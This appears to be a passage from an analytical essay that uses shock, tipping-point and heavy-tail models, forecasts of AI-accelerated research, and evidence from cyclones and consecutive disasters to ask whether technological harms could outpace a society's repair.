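Reliability engineers have worked with similar models for half a century. In *Shock Models and Wear Processes*, Esary, Marshall and Proschan (1973) analyzed a device hit by shocks at random times. In one version, damage from the shocks adds up until it exceeds a threshold and the device fails. This is the damage model without repair, in which damage arriving at 4 points a year would reach 100 in about 25 years. They also proved that if each shock a device survives makes it more likely to fail at the next, its risk of failure rises with age.

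Other models leave out accumulation. *On a terminating shock process with independent wear increments* (Cha and Finkelstein, 2009) explains that in an "extreme shock" model, usually only the current shock matters. For example, a wine glass may survive a thousand washes undamaged and then break in one fall, whereas a car tire fails from accumulated wear. Cha and Finkelstein combined the two kinds of failure, which also makes sense for a society, since it can both wear down and be destroyed by a single shock.

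Some of these models also include healing. *A Note on Shot-Noise and Reliability Modeling* assumes that a system's risk of failure depends on "residual stress", as with heart attack patients, whose death rate declines with time after the attack. This is close to the damage model with a steady repair rate. The version with a tipping point resembles the model in *Optimal Policies in Reliability Modelling of Systems Subject to Sporadic Shocks*, where helpful interventions gradually cancel out shocks until the net number of shocks reaches a first threshold. After that no healing is possible, and at a second threshold the system fails. In *Reliability and maintenance policies for a two-stage shock model with self-healing mechanism*, Zhao, Guo and Wang similarly let a machine heal only before a change point, and only after a long enough run of harmless shocks.

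Shocks can also make a system tougher. *Generalized extreme shock models with a possibly increasing threshold* (2010) lets the size of a fatal shock depend on earlier shocks, including cases where that size increases. For example, a bank might tighten its checks after a wave of fraud. The damage model doesn't include this kind of learning, so it is pessimistic for any society that learns from its losses. Engineers can test a shock model on thousands of identical machines until they break, but nobody can do this with countries.

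Ecologists have studied repeated disturbances in systems with tipping points. In *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018) alternate sudden "kicks" with periods of recovery, or "flow". In one example, a model fish population can grow to 100 kilotonnes but dies out if it falls below 20. With an average catch of 48 kilotonnes a year, the stock cycles stably between about 73 and 85 kilotonnes if the fleet takes 12 every three months, but dies out if it takes 40 every ten months.

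Regular fishing also shrinks the margin for other shocks. An unfished stock of 100 kilotonnes could lose almost 80 and recover. With a harvest of 12 every three months, a disease that killed 35 would cause the stock to collapse if fishing continued, because the effective tipping point has risen from 20 to 54. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the distance to the original threshold overestimates the resilience of a system under repeated disturbance. The same effect shrinks the margin in the damage model from 82 points to 20.

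Their mathematics also reveals how much it matters whether damage comes in small or large pieces. One of the growth curves they analyze is a quadratic, the same form as the damage model. If repair runs continuously between regular blows of k points each, their formula for the shortest bearable gap between blows becomes, with the numbers used here,

4 ln((100 + k)/(100 − k)) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. For blows of 2 points the bearable average is 12.5 points a year, as before. For blows of 25 points, which need a gap of just over two years, it is 12.2, and for blows of 50 it is 11.4. Only with enormous blows does the bearable average fall a long way. For 80-point blows it is 9.1, or one every 8.8 years. For moderate harms that come at regular intervals, then, the yearly average is a good guide to the danger.

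The flow-kick method is less helpful for real incidents because they are irregular. A system is safe if it can withstand even the worst combination of damage and recovery time, and it will fail if it cannot withstand even the mildest. When it can withstand some combinations but not others, Meyer and colleagues say that their framework does not currently predict the outcome. This is probably the usual case for societies.

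### Three ways to tip

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can leave a stable state. Slowly changing conditions may remove the stable state, random fluctuations may knock the system out of it, or conditions may change too quickly for the system to keep up. The paper is about the climate, but the classification applies to other systems too.

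In the damage model, an inflow above 12.5 removes the stable state, but random fluctuations become dangerous at lower inflows. If six incidents of 2 points arrive each year on average, but at random times, the average inflow is 12 and damage should settle near 40. At that level, only about a tenth of any small excess disappears each year, compared with two fifths at an inflow of 4, so damage from bad years accumulates. A rough calculation gives a standard deviation of about 11 points. The 20-point margin before the tipping point is therefore less than two standard deviations wide, and random variation alone would eventually push the society past it. With two random incidents a year, the standard deviation is about 3 points and the margin is 82.

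No margin is safe forever if incidents are random. *Stability of storage processes with general release rates* (Brešar, Mijatović and Sandrić, 2025) studies models that behave like a reservoir, which fills at random and drains at a rate that depends on its level. If drainage at high levels stays below the average inflow, the reservoir has no stable long-run behavior. The damage model has this weakness near the top of its scale, where repair almost stops. In practice, the risk depends on how long incidents take to exceed the margin, which would be an immensely long time for small incidents and a margin of 82 points.

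In this model, a burst of invention that rapidly raises the inflow cannot trigger the third mechanism, rate-induced tipping. Under the test given by Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, if a system's old stable state would lie on the wrong side of the new tipping point, a fast enough change can tip the system, even though a slow change between the same conditions would not. In the damage model, the old state is always on the safe side, because the stable level is never above 50 and the tipping point is never below 50. A society whose inflow jumps overnight from 4 to 12 ends up at a damage level of 40, as it would if the change took a century.

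Speed still matters through the size of the yearly inflow, and there is a closer connection. Rearranging the damage model gives

yearly change in D = λm − 12.5 + 0.005(D − 50)²

Ashwin and colleagues' first nonlinear example of rate-induced tipping has the same equation apart from scaling. In their example, a system tracks a moving target, D corresponds to how far the system lags behind, and the target's speed replaces the inflow. The value 12.5 becomes a critical speed, above which the system falls behind permanently. If D is read as the gap between the technologies in use and the rules, skills and defenses that people have developed for them, the model has a maximum pace of invention, above which the gap keeps growing instead of settling at a fixed size. This reading still assumes that a bigger gap eventually makes catching up harder.

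Ritchie and colleagues give a real example of speed mattering more than size. The operators of England's power grid had prepared for high demand after a football semi-final in 1990, when millions of viewers would switch on appliances. The match unexpectedly went to extra time and penalties. When it ended, demand rose so suddenly that the operators barely had time to react, and the country narrowly avoided a blackout. They had planned for the peak, so the limiting factor was arguably how fast demand rose.

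### One huge event or many moderate ones

One mathematical objection to the accumulative picture is that if the sizes of disasters have a heavy-tailed distribution, an extreme total usually comes from a single huge disaster rather than many moderate ones. Mathematicians call this the principle of the single big jump. In a heavy-tailed distribution, enormous values are rare, but much less rare than they would be for something like weight. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two strangers own a billion dollars together, one of them probably owns nearly all of it, whereas two strangers who weigh 260 kilograms together are probably both heavy.

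Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for N independent events. The chance that their total exceeds some very high level X is about the same as the chance that the largest event alone exceeds X. If sizes follow a power law and the smallest possible event has size L, that chance is roughly

N(L/X)^α

where α is the tail exponent. A low α means a heavy tail. When α is 1, an event twice as large is half as likely, and when α is 3, it is one eighth as likely.

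If two events are each at least 1 point in size and α is 1.5, the chance that one of them exceeds 100 points is about 2 in 1,000. The chance that both exceed 50 is about 8 in a million. One event above 100 points is therefore about 250 times as likely as two above 50. If the sizes had an exponential distribution instead, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls by the same percentage with each extra point, the single event would be only twice as likely as the pair.

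Wars, pandemics and cyberattacks all look heavy-tailed. The two world wars account for most of the battle deaths in wars between states since 1816. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, while those of 1957 and 1968 killed perhaps one to four million each. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost companies around $10 billion, thousands of times the cost of an ordinary data breach. The general pattern is hard to dispute, but the exponent is hard to estimate from a few giant cases, and a pure power law cannot hold at the largest sizes because a war's deaths cannot exceed the world's population.

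If harms from new technologies also follow this pattern, the worry about gray balls seems misplaced. A civilization that collapses would most likely do so because of one huge war or pandemic, and the dozens of moderate harms before it would add little to the total damage. Efforts to prevent collapse should then focus on the largest dangers.

### Whether the principle survives when damage slows repair

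The principle applies to totals far above the expected value, and much less to totals that have become normal. Suppose a decade brings 40 such events, with a minimum of 1 point and an α of 1.5. Their average size is 3, so the expected total is 120. A total above 100 would be unremarkable, although the chance that at least one of the 40 events exceeds 100 is only about 4 per cent. If technology raised the number of incidents until the usual yearly damage exceeded what a society could repair, the society could collapse without any single very large event.

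The way repair works also affects how often large backlogs of damage occur. Brešar and colleagues show that if repair is proportional to damage, large backlogs have the same tail exponent as the events that cause them, so the principle still broadly holds. If repair instead has a fixed maximum, such as the output of the country's only transformer factory, the exponent for backlogs falls by one. With an α of 2, an event ten times as large is a hundred times rarer, but a backlog ten times as large is only ten times rarer. This is because large blows take longer to clear when repair is capped, so the society spends much more of its time badly damaged.

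When damage slows repair enough to create a tipping point, the principle still describes the final shock well. *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel, 2007) discusses systems that return to a stable state after small random disturbances. If the disturbances have power-law tails, the system escapes in one big jump, and the average wait grows as the distance to the edge of the safe region raised to the power α. With much thinner tails, several large jumps acting together become important.

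Accumulated damage reduces the distance to the edge. In the damage model, moderate incidents cut the margin from 82 points to 20 when the inflow rises from 4 to 12. If wars and pandemics arrive separately, no more often than before, and their sizes follow a power law with an α of 1.5, a shock big enough to be fatal becomes about eight times as likely each year. One big event would still be the trigger, but about seven eighths of the risk would be due to the moderate damage that preceded it.

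The strength of this reply depends on the exponent α. With an α of 3, the smaller margin makes a fatal shock 70 times as likely. With an α of 0.5, it only doubles the risk, because a shock that exceeds 20 points has an even chance of exceeding 82. So the objection is strongest where tails are heaviest. If the worst wars are so large that they would destroy a healthy society almost as easily as a weakened one, preventing those wars matters more than repairing moderate damage.

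Moderate harms are also limited in size by definition, so no single one can push a society over the edge if its margin is wide enough. Wang and Rhee (2026) prove in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* that when jumps are capped in size, a system with one variable escapes through the smallest number of jumps that could carry it out. That number is the distance to the edge divided by the cap, rounded up. If no incident can exceed 15 points, it would take six incidents in quick succession to push a society with a margin of 82 over the edge, and two if the margin were 20. The theorem assumes that most disturbances are tiny compared with the margin, so it is only a rough guide to a society already near the edge.

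The two incidents can be years apart. At an inflow of 12, a 15-point incident raises damage from 40 to 55. Repair then barely exceeds the inflow, so damage takes 22 years to fall back to 45. A second 15-point incident during those 22 years pushes damage past 60. At an inflow of 4, the same society would have repaired most of the damage from the first incident within three years.

All these results assume that events are independent, or nearly so. Vezzani and colleagues extend the big jump principle to several processes with correlations and memory, so it can still hold when there is a little dependence. But *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) includes an example in which a single big jump explains only some of the extreme totals. The rest can come from a shared cause that makes many events large in the same period. If a war or a flaw common to many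 AI-designed products made a hundred technologies each do moderate harm at once, the damage would be as sudden as that from a single huge event.

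## Whether faster discovery outruns repair

AI could speed up repair as well as invention. A burst of new technologies would cause more incidents each year, but it would also bring quicker ways to find, fix and prevent damage. So even if invention accelerates as premise 1 requires, it doesn't follow that damage will arrive faster than society repairs it, as premise 3 requires.

### A century of progress in a decade

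*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times the human rate.

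As long as AI does only a small share of research, this growth hardly affects the total. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think it fairly likely that AI systems will collectively match human researchers within a decade or two. Once that happens, total research effort starts growing at roughly the AI rate.

Ten times the research effort would bring less than ten times the progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade, nearly doubling every year. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, even though training runs stop getting bigger and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Over ten years,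 AI research effort would grow about ten-million-fold, enough in their model for more than three centuries of progress.

They accept that research needs experiments and equipment as well as thinking, and therefore raise the required growth to 10,000-fold. The cautious scenario still exceeds this by a factor of a thousand, so they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless the world agrees to slow AI down.

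The margin is less certain than it looks, because the allowance for experiments is a guess. Extra thinking will not shorten a safety trial that has to follow patients for five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. This may save their main claim, but it makes the claim less relevant to gray balls, since a century of progress in number theory would not produce new solvents or drones.

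MacAskill and Moorhouse's other replies are more relevant. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most informative experiments, and could learn more from old data. People could run more experiments in parallel, and robots could eventually take over the manual work. They also expect robots to build more robots and factories, until industrial output doubles every few years or even months. That would remove most of the physical limits on new technology, but it would come later than the surge in research by AI, and people would still have to help build the first robots.

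### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse show what such a decade might be like by imagining the history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In this version, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

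MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that acceleration would be uneven, because people's thinking and learning are hard to speed up and many institutions follow fixed schedules. If every process sped up tenfold, including human thought, the same events would just happen sooner. They compare uneven acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

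They think rapid progress would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, but they do not claim it would be worse overall than slow progress. Ten dangerous years may carry less total risk than a hundred slightly safer ones.

### If everything speeds up together

The damage model makes this more precise. The yearly change in damage is the inflow minus the amount repaired:

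yearly change in D = λm − r(D)D

Here r(D) is the repair rate at damage level D. If incidents come k times as often and the repair rate is k times as high at every level of damage, the right-hand side becomes k(λm − r(D)D). This is zero at the same values of D as before, so the stable level and the tipping point don't change. If incidents are random, damage goes through the same ups and downs k times as fast, with the same long-run average.

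A k-fold acceleration makes dangerous moments k times as frequent per year. If a society had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being pushed past its tipping point, a tenfold acceleration would raise that to about 1 in 100. The risk per invention would stay the same, because the society would also go through ten times as many inventions each year. But people would notice the difference, since a government elected for four years would face as many incidents as used to occur in forty.

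Earthquakes and solar storms would not become more frequent. If discovery and repair both ran ten times as fast, a society would suffer a tenth as many of these disasters per century's worth of progress, and would have repaired more of the damage from one before the next struck. Uniform acceleration therefore improves a society's chances of surviving natural disasters, while its chances of surviving technological ones stay the same per invention.

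Average damage rises only if repair lags behind. Suppose a society starts with an inflow of 4 points a year, and incidents then become ten times as frequent. In the version of the model where damage slows repair, the result depends on how much faster repair becomes:

| Repair speeds up | Damage settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 | 91 |
| 5 times | 20 | 80 |
| 4 times | 28 | 72 |
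| 3 times | No stable level; 60 after ten years | None |
| Not at all | No stable level; 100 after three years | None |

Repair can therefore lag far behind without disaster. This imaginary society copes if repair speeds up by a factor of at least 3.2 while incidents speed up by a factor of ten. Even if repair sped up only by a factor of three, the society would get through an accelerated decade with 60 points of damage, and would then recover if the inflow returned to 4. But it would have little margin for other shocks for much of that decade, and would end up with none if the burst continued.

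A few slow steps are enough to cause a lag this large. Suppose repairing a typical piece of damage takes a year: nine months of work that AI can do ten times as fast, and three months that it cannot speed up at all. The nine months shrink to about 27 days, so the whole repair takes about 3.9 months. That is only 3.1 times as fast as before, just short of what the society needs. Even if AI cut the nine months to nothing, repair would be only four times as fast.

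### What could lag and what could speed up

AI could probably speed up any part of repair that consists mostly of reading, writing and calculating. It could detect an unfamiliar toxin in thousands of water samples, write patches for flawed software, or design a vaccine. It could also do much of the administrative work after a disaster, such as checking insurance claims and matching homeless families with empty apartments.

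The slow steps in repair mostly involve people who have to meet, agree, learn or build. A legislature needs a majority, and a court has to hear both sides. Training a nurse takes years. Utilities often wait two years or more for large power transformers they have ordered. Residents may keep buying bottled water long after the tap water is safe.

Vaccines show both kinds of step. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but the public couldn't get it until December. Most of the time in between went to trials and manufacturing, and some went to procedure. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

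A notice period is much easier to shorten than a trial. Parliaments can pass emergency laws in a day, and many did so in 2020. Some lags last only as long as people tolerate them, and a society harmed by several new technologies might tolerate fewer. But notice periods and court hearings exist partly to catch mistakes. A government that dropped them all might repair damage faster but also cause more, for instance by approving a harmful treatment or closing the wrong factory.

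The hardest delay to remove may be the time it takes to learn what harm a technology does. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people breathe it in. If chemists invented twenty asbestos-like materials in one year, better laboratory tests might identify some of them as dangerous, but conclusive evidence about human health could still take decades, and the damage would build up unseen in the meantime.

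### Evidence from AI research and mathematics

The best evidence that AI is already accelerating discovery comes from AI research. A team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic. The team examined internal data on the company's models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

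*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is only 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. But the public figures are only part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

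METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and he counts this extra computing power separately. The dispute matters for other fields because a chemical company cannot expand its laboratories as quickly as an AI company can rent computers.

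The gap between faster researchers and faster progress matters even more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers must be working if Anthropic's overall rate of progress has doubled. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If only software progress has accelerated, it must be two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labor, so labor must rise four- to ninefold. Because each further improvement is harder to find, Cotra guesses the true figure is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold.

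Ten times the labor has therefore produced roughly twice the progress, in a field whose experiments run on computers. Suppose, as an invented example, that labor matters less in materials science because most of the work consists of making and testing samples, and that the rate of progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.2. Ten times the labor would then make progress only 1.6 times as fast (10^0.2). A ten million-fold increase, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, would still make it 25 times as fast, if the formula held over such a range. The formula would not hold if some tests took a fixed number of months.

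Cotra doesn't expect the acceleration to stay at twofold. Better AI makes researchers faster, and faster researchers build better AI, so she thinks the speed-up could compound very rapidly. Her argument is about AI capabilities, and whether more capable AI would lead to more inventions of every kind is a separate question.

Mathematics has changed even more abruptly. djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI models had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the last few months of 2026, AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved many open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous. In October alone, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced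 math* that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing power.

These results show that AI can transform a field in little more than a year, though this may have little effect on physical technology in the short run. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he has no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually prove useful if mathematicians took the time to understand them. He also notes that people could have AI understand and apply the ideas, which would remove one of the delays.

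### Laboratories, factories and buyers

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check a proof within hours, cheaply and safely, so a model can try a thousand approaches and discard the failures. Software is similar where good tests exist. A new pesticide, however, has to work on real insects, survive rain, and leave a safe residue on the crop, and a field trial takes a growing season. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller speed-up in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

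Even a pesticide that works can accumulate in rivers only after a company has built a plant to make it, persuaded regulators to approve it and sold it to farmers, who may want to see a neighbor use it first. If AI designed a hundred new pesticides next year, farmers would not spray a hundred times as much. They might use the best three and ignore the others. The number of inventions could therefore rise much faster than the number of incidents.

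Other gray balls need far less. Voice-cloning software spreads by download and works on the first day. A new method of breaking into computers needs neither a factory nor a buyer. Weapons fall in between, because a design for a toxin or a small drone may come from a simulation, but somebody still has to obtain materials and make it work. If the evidence from AI research and mathematics applies to any kind of gray ball, it applies to software.

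A burst consisting almost entirely of software would fall heavily on banks, communications and public trust, and much less on rivers and hospitals. Because the harms would be so alike, they would overlap more (premise 2), but the same defenders could deal with many of them, using tools that had sped up just as much.

### Slow adoption as a brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how quickly AI affects society more than the pace of progress in AI capabilities will. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they criticize predictions of a compressed century for often ignoring organizational, regulatory and social bottlenecks. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers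 and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

If they are right, premise 1 is somewhat doubtful. If invention accelerates tenfold but companies and households adopt new technologies only twice as fast, incidents from widely used products might only double. In the damage model, raising the inflow from 4 to 8 without improving repair leaves the society at 20 points of damage, with a margin of 60, which is a real loss but far from collapse.

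The same bottlenecks also slow down repair. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A deliberately released disease would spread without any such delay. Similarly, a fraudster can start using a new tool immediately, while a bank has to test a countermeasure, train its staff and avoid locking out honest customers. Slow adoption therefore protects society from products that do harm only when millions of people buy them, such as a toxic solvent, but can leave it more exposed to harms that need only a few determined users.

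However, determined users also face limits. Criminal groups need trustworthy members and ways to launder money, and many will keep using an old method while it still pays. Bostrom's argument about easy nukes assumed that a few people want mass destruction, and AI does not obviously increase their number. So even for weapons, the number of incidents need not rise in proportion to the number of inventions.

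Kapoor and colleagues treat a bottleneck as something to investigate and perhaps remove. For example, they ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing. They also call resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Their position is thus compatible with premise 3, though if they are right, a sudden flood of physical technologies is less likely.

### Growth that shortens a dangerous period

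Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell raise a less intuitive objection in their working paper *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that faster growth can reduce the total chance of catastrophe even if it raises the chance in a given year. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes the reasoning in Aschenbrenner's original model from 2020. A larger economy runs a greater risk each year, but a faster-growing society becomes rich enough to put safety first sooner, so it goes through fewer dangerous years.

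*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula from a later version of the model, in slightly different notation:

m = m̃ C^ε x^β

Here m is the risk of extinction at a given time, m̃ is a constant, and C is consumption. People consume a share x of output and give up the rest to reduce risk. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly risk responds to C and x respectively. Suppose, with invented values, that ε is 1 and β is 4. If consumption doubles, risk doubles, but cutting the consumed share from 100 to 84 per cent brings risk back to about its original level, since 0.84^4 is about 0.5.

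Societies become more willing to make this sacrifice as they get richer. A second car adds less to a person's life than the first, but that life is still worth protecting. Risk therefore rises at first as consumption grows, then falls as people spend more on safety. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality.

The benefit of speed depends on where the risk comes from. Say that a society needs 50 years to get through the dangerous part of the curve, with a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Its total risk is 9.5 per cent. If it grows twice as fast, it needs only 25 years:

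| Yearly risk at double speed | Total risk over 25 years |
|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent (unchanged) | 4.9 per cent |
| 0.3 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| 0.4 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 0.8 per cent | 18.2 per cent |

The first row describes the danger of living with a technology, such as a nuclear stockpile that might go off by accident in any year. Getting past that danger quickly is a clear gain. In the third row, each new invention carries its own risk. By the scaling argument, twice as many inventions a year means twice the yearly risk for half as long, so the total stays the same. Doubling the pace is harmful only if it more than doubles the yearly risk, as in the last row, and lagging repair could have that effect.

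The formula does not include a backlog. Each year's risk depends only on that year's consumption and safety spending, so in the formula a society becomes safer as soon as it spends more. If the money goes toward more inspectors and a stronger grid, it may take years to have much effect. That delay hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, but in a compressed decade it could last for most of the dangerous period.

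The model also assumes that somebody will notice the danger and act on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the later fall in risk. It also discusses a case where powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone realizes that growth is increasing the risk, so the safety spending never happens. Gray balls create a milder version of the same problem. No single one looks like a threat to civilization, so a government may see little reason to give up 16 per cent of national output because of them.

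Still, anyone who wants to slow invention in general has to answer the objection. A slower pace gives institutions more time to deal with each invention, but it also leaves people exposed to existing dangers for longer. The case for delay is strongest where repair is slow and existing dangers are small.

### Antidotes and other good inventions

Faster discovery would draw white balls from the urn sooner, and some of these beneficial technologies would counteract dangerous ones. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* uses this point to argue for wide and fast progress. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems, for instance, might counter bioterrorism. If every dangerous ball has at least one such antidote in the urn, drawing several balls at once is safer than drawing them one at a time, because a danger and its antidote may come out together.

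The effect is small unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. If the urn holds 100 balls, including one danger and one antidote, and people draw them one at a time in random order, the danger comes first half the time. With batches of ten, the two have a 9 in 99 chance of sharing a batch, so the danger comes first about 45 per cent of the time. Even with batches of fifty, it comes first about 25 per cent of the time.

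Speeding up discovery helps more than widening it. Suppose a danger would appear in year 10 and its antidote in year 20. If invention were ten times as fast, they would appear in years 1 and 2, and the period of vulnerability would shrink from ten years to one. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that acceleration brings late inventions forward by more years than early ones, which shortens the wait for any antidote that follows its danger. But if attackers also use AI to strike ten times as often, just as many incidents would occur in the shorter period. And if the antidote takes five years to build after its invention, the period shrinks only to about six years.

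The assumption that every danger has an antidote is easier to defend for black balls than for gray ones. The essay's argument for it relies on black balls being extremely rare, at most about one in 500 million, so that there are plenty of white balls for each. Gray balls are common, and many have remedies that are easy to invent but laborious to carry out. For example, we already know how to remove asbestos from an old school by sending in workers with masks. More inventions would help mainly by making the removal cheaper, perhaps by using robots for the dangerous work.

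Beneficial inventions that counteract no particular danger also help, because they make people richer. A wealthier country can pay for more repair crews, keep spare transformers in a warehouse and compensate victims of fraud before they lose their homes. This may be the most important offset, since it works against every kind of damage. But the government has to collect some of the new wealth, and extra money helps less where something else is scarce. Doubling the budget for judges, for example, does not produce experienced judges the following year.

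Timing may then matter as much as the total number of good inventions. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures that would protect against many biological threats, including lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light, stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, and systems for tracking new pathogens. These need factories, installers and trained staff, the parts of repair that AI may be slowest to accelerate. A country that put the measures in place early would have finished this slow work before the burst of invention began.

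## What repeated shocks have done to societies

The damage model's results depend heavily on whether damage slows repair, leaves it unchanged or makes people work harder at it. Past storms, droughts and bad harvests provide some evidence on this, though it appears to conflict. Countries hit by cyclones are still poorer twenty years later than they would otherwise have been, yet prehistoric populations that went through frequent downturns seem to have coped better with them. Nearly all the shocks studied were natural and local, and none came from a rapid run of inventions. The evidence can therefore help explain when people recover and learn, but not how much harm a burst of new technologies would do.

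### Income lost to cyclones

Cyclones are useful for studying lasting damage because they strike at random times, and meteorologists can measure them without relying on government reports of losses. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, reconstructed the winds of about 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008. They averaged the wind over each country and compared its economic growth before and after each storm.

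Economists had made four predictions about how a disaster affects a country's economy. It might speed up growth by creating demand for new goods. It might hurt at first but leave the country better off once modern buildings and machines had replaced old ones. Income might fall and then return to its earlier trend, or it might stay below that trend permanently.

The last prediction fits the data best. Income per person fell further below its trend for about fifteen years and had not begun to catch up after twenty. In countries exposed to cyclones, about one year in ten brings winds strong enough to leave income 7.4 per cent lower two decades later, a loss similar to that from a banking crisis. Winds in the worst one year in a hundred leave it 14.9 per cent lower. The pattern appears in both rich and poor countries.

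Losses that last this long accumulate. If each one-in-ten storm year lowered income by 7.4 per cent, five of them would leave income 32 per cent below where it would otherwise have been. Such losses are also hard to see because each consists of slightly slower growth over fifteen years, which a finance minister looking at the yearly figures would probably blame on something else.

Cyclones show less sign of compounding. Losses are roughly proportional to wind speed, so strong storms do not do disproportionate damage. Countries with more experience of cyclones also lose less from the same wind, whereas they would lose more if each storm made the next one worse. Hsiang and Jina attribute these smaller losses to costly investments in protection.

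The countries' economies also kept growing. Over twenty years an average country's income rises by about 50 per cent, so one that suffered a one-in-ten storm year would still end up about 40 per cent richer, though poorer than it would have been without the storms. It would not necessarily be weaker than before. This evidence therefore supports accumulation (premise 3) much better than it supports falling state capacity and resilience (premise 4).

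The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Hsiang and Jina controlled for temperature using a different weather dataset, the twenty-year loss shrank by over a third and was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this mainly to small islands missing from that dataset, and the loss became significant again when they excluded countries that cyclones never hit.

Adding up the losses over decades is even more doubtful. Hsiang and Jina's simulations imply that cyclones should have made the Philippines grow 6.2 percentage points a year more slowly than China, but the actual gap was only 5.6. Cyclones would then explain the whole gap, leaving no role for China's economic reforms. Hsiang and Jina advise caution about these simulations, and the comparison with China suggests that we can't estimate the total loss by multiplying the estimated loss from one storm by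 the number of storms.

### A second disaster before recovery

A storm that hits before the damage from an earlier one is repaired is closer to the situation in premise 3. *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters* (de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues) uses the term "consecutive disasters" for two or more disasters whose direct impacts overlap in space before recovery from the first is complete. The second may be unrelated to the first. In 2010, for example, an earthquake struck Haiti while the country was still recovering from several tropical cyclones 18 months earlier. The earthquake left 1.5 million people homeless and contributed to the return of cholera after more than a century, which put further pressure on hospitals and emergency services.

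Haiti is a good example of overlap but weak evidence of how much the overlap mattered, because the magnitude 7.0 earthquake would have been terrible in any year. A smaller case shows the mechanism more clearly. Floods in Tasmania in late January 2016 used up first responders' resources, which made it harder for them to deal with wildfires in February, although neither disaster caused the other.

When disasters overlap, the second can also look less costly because the first has already destroyed some of the property. If an earthquake follows a cyclone, for example, insurers may pay out less for the earthquake because some houses were already gone. But the families who lived in those houses may now be in tents, where a landslide is far more dangerous. A government that tracked only property damage could conclude that its people were becoming safer.

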